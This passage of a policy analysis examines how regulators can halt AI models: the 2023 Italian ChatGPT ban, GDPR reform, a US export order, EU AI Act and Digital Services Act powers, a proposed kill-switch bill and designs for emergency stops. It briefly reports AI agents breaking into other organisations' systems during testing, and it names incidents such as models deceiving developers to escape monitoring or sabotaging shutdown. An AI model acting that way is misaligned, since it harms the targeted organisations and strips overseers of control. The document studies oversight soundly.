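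That result depends on the block stopping attackers as often as it stops everyone else. Someone planning a serious attack has a stronger reason to get around it than someone who wants help with an email. If the block stopped only half of the attackers, the chance of a successful attack would fall from 63% to 39%.

So friction works best against people who act on impulse or who would need a lot of help from the model. It is also useful when delay itself helps, such as when software companies need two weeks to fix vulnerabilities that a new model can find. It does much less against a patient and well-funded group, especially if one success is enough to cause the disaster. A halt that lasts for years would give such a group time to find a way around it, and the developers of open models time to catch up.

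## Whether politicians let a regulator keep a halt in place

A halt that lasts for months also depends on politicians tolerating it. People and companies that lose a service complain to politicians, who can pressure the regulator or change the law behind the halt. No government has had to defend a long halt of a widely used model, so the evidence comes from short halts and from arguments over the GDPR.

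### Salvini and the ban on ChatGPT

A deputy prime minister publicly criticised the Garante's 2023 order two days after OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. On 2 April Matteo Salvini, the leader of the right-wing League, called the decision "disproportionate" on Instagram, according to a Reuters story carried by FXEmpire. He also argued that practically all online services have privacy problems and asked for ChatGPT to return quickly, Wanted in Rome reported.

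On the Tuesday, Salvini told foreign journalists in Rome that many young people, companies and start-ups used ChatGPT for work, and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. Futurism's *AI Italiano* also quotes his argument that if only one of the 27 EU countries had blocked ChatGPT, either the other 26 were asleep or Italy had gone too far. However, Cyber Security Hub's *Italy bans ChatGPT over data privacy concerns* reported that the Irish and French authorities had contacted the Garante to learn more about its decision. They showed interest but did not endorse the decision, and the Garante seems to have had no prominent defender in the Italian government.

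Salvini could complain about the order but not lift it, because the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of ministers and Italy cannot amend an EU law by itself. These protections help a regulator that wants to keep a halt in place for months.

Governments do have slower ways to influence a regulator, such as appointments. In September 2025 Ireland made Niamh Sweeney, a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland, one of the DPC's three commissioners. PPC Land reported that the privacy group noyb said a Big Tech lobbyist was now policing Big Tech. The appointment has not obviously made the DPC more lenient. In November and December 2026 it got X to stop training on data gathered by its Grok Bot agent, and several other companies to drop plans to train on private messages.

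### Whether pressure shortened the ban

When ChatGPT returned on 28 April 2023, the Garante's tone was much friendlier. It said it was satisfied with OpenAI's measures and acknowledged the company's progress in combining new technology with respect for people's rights. The law firm Lewis Silkin speculated that the change in tone could be a response to the criticism, but it did not say that the criticism had shortened the ban.

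The simpler explanation for the documented events is that the Garante let the service return because OpenAI had more or less met the conditions it set on 11 April. There is no public evidence that a minister asked the Garante to hurry.

Luka asked the Garante to lift its order against Replika on 31 March and waited 12 weeks for terms, while OpenAI asked the same for ChatGPT on 6 April and had terms five days later. Political pressure might explain the difference, but so might OpenAI's readiness to negotiate or the greater number of people who had lost a tool they used for work. If pressure did play a part, it did not deter the Garante for long, since the regulator banned DeepSeek less than two years later.

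### The turn against the GDPR

A minister cannot overrule a data protection authority, but EU legislators can change the law it enforces. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, called for "a radical simplification" of the GDPR.

Draghi (2025) argued in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that training AI models takes vast amounts of public web data, and that doubt about whether companies may use it causes costly delays. He said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. He added that the US had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. He wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their capabilities and demonstrated risks. A regulator that had to wait for demonstrated risks would find it hard to justify an emergency halt.

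On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop and run AI. IAPP reported that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, said this was "not a reopening of the GDPR" and that all the existing safeguards would apply.

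The best argument for the change is that many developers already train on this basis without knowing whether a court will accept it. A clear rule would most help small European firms, which are less able to afford a long dispute or retraining a model. Under the proposal, developers would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights and minimise the data they use, according to Inside Privacy.

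Privacy groups doubt that the safeguards would be very effective. In October 2026 noyb complained that the national governments' version assumes that the company's interest prevails. That version would cover people who have never used the company's products, and chats and posts they wrote decades ago. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, expects the largest American companies to benefit most because they hold the most data, and calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

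His point about who benefits is a good argument against the claim that the change would help Europe catch up. But noyb probably overstates the change when it says companies could do "basically anything" with data in the context of AI. The text still relies on Article 6 of the GDPR, which contains the balancing test, and it keeps a right to object.

### Where the proposal stands

As of December 2026, the proposal is not law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the national governments agreed their position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Germany voted against because it disliked the plans for cookie banners and wanted an impact assessment first, not to defend privacy. It had earlier tried to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether.

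Other governments objected to the AI clause during the talks. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real people's data and to anonymise the data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

The European Parliament is also divided. One of its two lead negotiators, the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. The other, the Finnish conservative Aura Salla, wants "a real deregulation agenda". They are working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating with the governments only after that.

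If the clause passes, it will weaken one of the grounds for a halt, but regulators will still have the power to order a halt. The Garante had four main reasons for stopping ChatGPT, and only one was the legal basis for training, so it could still have acted on the other three. An order that relied only on the legal basis, like the ones noyb wanted against Meta, would be much harder to defend.

The slow pace of legislation gives a regulator some protection. Fifteen months will have passed between the Commission's proposal and Parliament's position, so a company under a halt could not expect a new law to lift it within months. Legislators are more likely to weaken future halts than to end one already in place.

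### Pressure from Washington

The US government was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance complained about the GDPR's cost to smaller firms. Later that month, the White House threatened tariffs in a memorandum over foreign taxes, fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. In Brussels that November, Howard Lutnick, who later signed the order against Anthropic, tied lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

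Some people think this pressure produced the Omnibus. Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, wrote that "no one is fooled over the transatlantic origin" of attempts to unpick EU digital law. The legal publisher Chambers calls the effect on US trade relations a major reason for the EU's review of its technology rules. The EU was certainly in a weak position. Draghi noted that the EU's dependence on American defence was one reason given for accepting a trade deal "largely on American terms".

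But there is little evidence that American pressure led directly to the proposed GDPR changes. Lutnick made his demand five days after the Commission published the proposal, and American complaints were mostly about laws on online platforms and competition. The pressure probably made the Commission keener to be seen simplifying, but European companies had been asking for simpler rules too.

### Reactions to the order against Anthropic

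The US order of June 2026 tests whether politicians tolerate a halt more readily when the reason is security. European politicians objected within days, but mostly to their dependence on a foreign government and much less to stopping a dangerous model.

The Decoder reported that the European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory" and called for more technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Fortune (2026) reported that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Salla said that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government might switch off overnight.

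A few experts did discuss whether the halt was justified. Anselm Küsters, of the Centrum für Europäische Politik in Freiburg, said that bypassed safeguards were a poor reason to withdraw a model worldwide, because attackers can get past the safeguards of any model (quoted in News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). A commentary published by IAPP was more sympathetic, describing the order as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool and noting that Americans had lost the models too.

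American companies did not unite against the order. Several had contacted officials before it was issued, and even Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models. X, by contrast, had called the DPC's action over Grok "unwarranted". Companies may therefore accept intervention more readily for security than for privacy, though some of them compete with Anthropic and so had less reason to object to the order.

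None of this shows that a security halt could last. The order drew questions from both parties in Congress even though it lasted less than three weeks. Unlike the Garante, which could ignore Salvini, the Commerce Department answers to the president, so its halt lasts only as long as the White House wants it to.

The order may have helped the campaign against European privacy law. Salla argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data, and an American switch-off makes developing AI in Europe look more urgent. But there is no evidence that the order changed any votes, and the Commission had made its proposal seven months before it.

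### The calls to slow down

Since then, people inside the industry have asked for slower progress. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies backed this in a public statement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but left the details open.

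These statements would give a regulator political cover that the Garante lacked in 2023. A minister would find it harder to call a halt excessive if the developers' own chief executives had said they were moving too fast.

The companies have promised much less than a halt. Amodei and Altman committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would help a regulator learn about dangers but would not let anyone stop a model. Each chief executive also says no company can slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Amodei thinks even the democracies together can slow down only so much without losing their lead over China. The companies have also spent money on the assumption of fast growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite one estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

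So the chief executives might accept a halt that applied to all their competitors too, but fight one that applied only to their own company. Most halts so far have applied to a single company. The calls have not visibly changed European policy either, since the national governments approved the clause on AI training about a month later.

### Whether halts cause the backlash

If halts themselves turn politicians against regulators, each halt makes the next one harder, and a regulator should save its power for real emergencies. If the backlash comes from a wider worry about competitiveness, the regulator would gain little by holding back.

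Salvini's criticism was clearly a reaction to a halt, but the change in EU policy seems to have come more from economic worries. Draghi did not mention the ban on ChatGPT, Meta's pause or any other halt, and he spent much more of his speech on energy, investment and industry. The Omnibus came more than two and a half years after the ban and also deals with cookie banners and the reporting of cyberattacks. Slaughter and May noted that more than 40 European chief executives had asked for a pause in parts of the AI Act that no regulator had yet enforced.

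The governments' positions also fit this explanation. Ströbele Romero reports that Germany pushed hardest for looser rules, and that Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark also wanted further changes. None of these countries had blocked ChatGPT, and Italy, which had blocked it, is not named among them.

The two explanations overlap, however. Draghi may have had Meta's year-long pause in mind when he complained about delays to AI in Europe, and the clause on legitimate interests would settle the question that caused the pause. People who already wanted deregulation may have used halts as examples.

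Comparing countries before and after a halt would give better evidence. If halts cause the backlash, politicians and voters should turn against the regulator mainly where people lost a service, and more sharply the longer it was gone. If concern about competitiveness is the cause, opinion should shift at about the same time everywhere. The Commission's records could also show how often companies cited particular halts when they lobbied for the Omnibus. The Commission might have collected some of this evidence in a full impact assessment, but it did not do one, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*.

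## Whether newer AI laws supply the missing power

Italy stopped ChatGPT with a privacy law, and the United States stopped Fable 5 with an export law. Legislators did not write either law to address dangerous AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw a model because of what the model might do. As of early December, there is no public sign that it has used this power.

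### What the Commission can require

The EU's AI Act supplies the power. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* cites risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks.

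A part of the Commission called the AI Office does the investigating. Normally there would be three steps:

1. *Information.* Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. *Evaluation.* The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official online text of that provision, lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt this. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
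3. *Measures.* Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Perez points out that a developer that refuses the safety regulator's request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The GDPR's maximum fine for disobeying a limitation order is higher, so defying the safety regulator could cost less than defying the privacy regulator.

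The Act is unclear about how much evidence a withdrawal needs. Before the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal doesn't mention an evaluation. The Commission could argue that it may skip the evaluation in an emergency. The developer would reply that the harsher measure cannot need less evidence than the milder one, and a court might well agree. Developers also have a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear them afterwards. A halt within days therefore seems legally possible, but nobody has tested it.

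The Commission could only take the model off the EU market. A developer would probably comply by geoblocking 27 countries, and people could get around that with a VPN, as some Italians did in 2023. The model would keep running elsewhere, and the developer could go on training its successor.

### The first four months

Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order measures or impose fines until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported. The US government stopped Fable 5 seven weeks before those powers took effect.

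Later amendments did not move that date. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), the EU has adopted the AI Act part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The official texts of Articles 92 and 93 show no changes.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. A spokesman answered that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

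In October Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

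The difficulty is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since these incidents arose during testing. But developers of models with systemic risk must also reduce risks that stem from a model's "development". If the exemption prevails over this duty, the Commission may have no power over an unreleased model like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

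The Commission may also struggle to judge a model for itself. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

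A second EU law now covers ChatGPT as a service. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around the end of December. OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to public security, public health and children, among other things.

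Under Article 70, the Commission can order interim measures if it has opened a case, has preliminary evidence of a breach, and sees an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users. The measures last for a fixed, renewable period. A company that ignores them risks a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage that the AI Act sets for a developer that refuses to withdraw a model. The article does not list the permitted measures, so the Commission could perhaps suspend a feature or the whole service.

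The nearest precedent is from April 2024, when the Commission said it intended to suspend a scheme that rewarded users of the TikTok Lite app for tasks such as watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme in the EU within days, before the Commission ordered it to. As with X and the DPC a few months later, the threat was enough, though TikTok gave up only one feature of a minor app.

The requirement of damage to users fits a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm much better than one that helps a criminal attack a hospital, because the patients may never have used the chatbot. The Commission must also suspect a breach, but once OpenAI has a legal duty to reduce risks to public security, failing to do so is a breach. That duty addresses the danger much more directly than the GDPR does.

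The Digital Services Act also covers companies that refuse to comply. If a breach continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the Commission can ask the national regulator to seek a court order restricting access to the service for four weeks at a time. The Garante had no similar power to use against DeepSeek. However, the Commission must exhaust its other powers first, so this would be too slow for an emergency.

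### What American law adds

The US government has shown that it can stop a model, but Congress has passed no law on when it should. Neither President Trump's executive order of June 2026 nor the accord he signed with executives from six companies in September lets anyone order a stop. The order tells officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section creating the scheme rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The accord, which covers controls and audits, is also voluntary, and according to Perez it does not mention halting a system.

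California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the official who receives a report the power to stop the model or instructions for handling the report.

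Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors may uncover a danger, but they cannot order a developer to stop. Perez concludes that, in general, the state laws create duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to interrupt a system. The closest thing to an exception is a California law on labelling. If a customer modifies a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

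The proposal closest to filling the gap is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Large developers would have to maintain the technical means to cut off users, stop a model from producing output, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means. A developer given such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would check by audit or inspection. The developer could request reconsideration within 48 hours, with an answer due within five days, but the request would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Penalties for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.

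The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, escaping control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents inside structured testing do not count. Fable 5 had probably done none of these things when the government stopped it, in which case the bill would not have authorised that order.

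The bill's definitions also leave gaps. The bill covers a company only if it makes the technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A strict reading would exclude any model used only inside its developer's offices and any model in its first year on the market. The Secretary could adjust the definitions, but a court might object to a broad change. The bill is still in committee.

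### What past incidents suggest

Perez's finding that most harmful AI systems are not stopped comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements using rules set in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

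| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but the legal or institutional means was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

The last three rows cover the 972 incidents, about 80% of the total, that had no stop. In the other 241, a company, an agency or a court usually made the stop. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32.

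Perez counted only interruptions of a harm in progress as stops, which affects the 80% figure. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was over. The database also omits successful stops that nobody reported, and it contains many deepfakes and other informational harms. Perez treated harms from AI-made content that spreads on platforms as cases where the law was missing, which accounts for part of the 506.

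The classifications are also uncertain. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models' answers had matched, and changed five.

In 30 of the 35 agent cases, the missing element was technical. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, far too few to show whether a legal order could stop the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face.

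Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in seven. These include the AI Act, the California labelling law, and two Chinese measures that let regulators suspend a service. A Korean law comes closer to an emergency power by letting the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this would work with the power spread across so many agencies. In Vietnam, officials can require a suspension after a serious incident. So some regulators can stop an AI system because of the danger it poses, but not in the countries whose companies build the leading models.

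The count of 40 includes only laws that are mainly about AI. It therefore excludes the GDPR, under which ChatGPT was taken offline, and the US export rules, under which Fable 5 was. As a result, it understates what governments can do in practice, though perhaps not what they have clear authority to do.

### Two designs for a better stop

Perez would require each company that an AI agent depends on to maintain a way to stop its part. One may run the model, another the program that gives it tasks, and a third the computers they run on. Perez's reason is that stopping the model leaves in place any instructions it has already sent, while stopping the program leaves the model available to others.

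An oversight agency could then order cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a particular activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would give reasons, state the conditions for restarting the activity, and expire soon unless the agency showed again that it was needed. Affected companies could get a prompt review.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent supervisor inside each participating developer. The supervisor would have an employee's access and could forbid the developer from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. An emergency stop would be short, with a fast appeal, and only an outside body could extend it. At first,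 the arrangement would rest on a contract. They admit that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, and that lasting oversight will need legislation.

The table compares how these designs and the laws above would handle four failures in the privacy cases: DeepSeek's refusal, users getting around a block, the transfer of the OpenAI case from the Garante to Ireland, and regulators' limited knowledge.

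| | Refusal | Leakage | Change of regulator | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | Fines only | Not repaired | Repaired: the Commission alone supervises these models | Partly: access to models, but few staff |
| Digital Services Act | Court-ordered restriction as a last resort | Not repaired | Repaired for the stricter duties | Partly: risk reports and audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Large daily fines, mainly useful against US companies | Mostly, except for downloaded models and substitutes | Repaired within the US | Partly: reports within 15 days |
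| Perez's infrastructure orders | Largely, if the host is within reach | Mostly, except on private machines | Depends on the law | Partly: access for outside evaluators |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | Not repaired: a developer can leave | Repaired for models it stops before release | Partly: the supervisor stays with the developer | Best of the five |

Perez's proposal would help most when a developer refuses to obey an order. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company can switch them off anyway. But DeepSeek's machines in China would still be out of Italy's reach. Italian companies could at most refuse to let DeepSeek's agents use their services.

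The supervisor is the only one of the five designed to stop a training run. It would also have the best chance of noticing a danger inside a company. A supervisor with the same access as OpenAI's engineers might have understood what the company's agents were doing in May 2026 before the engineers did, or might have missed it too.

The two proposals would work better together, since the supervisor could supply the evidence and the agency could issue an order that the developer cannot escape by cancelling a contract.

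### What a lawful emergency stop would need

Other industries have had emergency stops for decades. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. The planes could fly again only after specified repairs. The Clean Air Act lets the US environmental regulator issue an order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days. Together with the AI cases, these suggest what a law would have to settle:

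- *Evidence.* The regulator should be able to act on credible signs of serious, imminent harm, without waiting for an incident. It should have to give its reasons in writing, if necessary only to the company and a court.
- *Target.* The law should say whether an order can cover a training run or a developer's internal use. The June order covered internal use only by Anthropic's foreign staff.
- *Duration.* The order should lapse within weeks unless the regulator produces new evidence. An appeal should be quick but should not suspend it.
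- *Restart.* The regulator should publish what the developer has to fix, as the Garante did, and say who will check.
- *Jurisdiction.* The regulator that issues the order should keep the case, including any penalty for disobedience, even if the company later opens an office elsewhere.

A short halt on one model would be much easier to defend in court than a long halt on the whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, so the government withdrew it and issued another with much the same effect. This is a problem for the chief executives who say they can slow down only if their rivals do too, because halting the whole industry may require evidence about every company.

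Stopping a system can also cause harm, particularly once hospitals or power companies depend on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the Secretary consider disruption to critical infrastructure when setting the rules for shutdowns. A regulator might sensibly cut off one group of users, or move everyone to an older model, before shutting the system down completely.

A regulator can also fail by not using the power it has. Switzerland's financial supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor record its decisions not to act and submit them for review. The same rule would be useful for the Commission, which would otherwise never have to explain why it left a dangerous model on the market.
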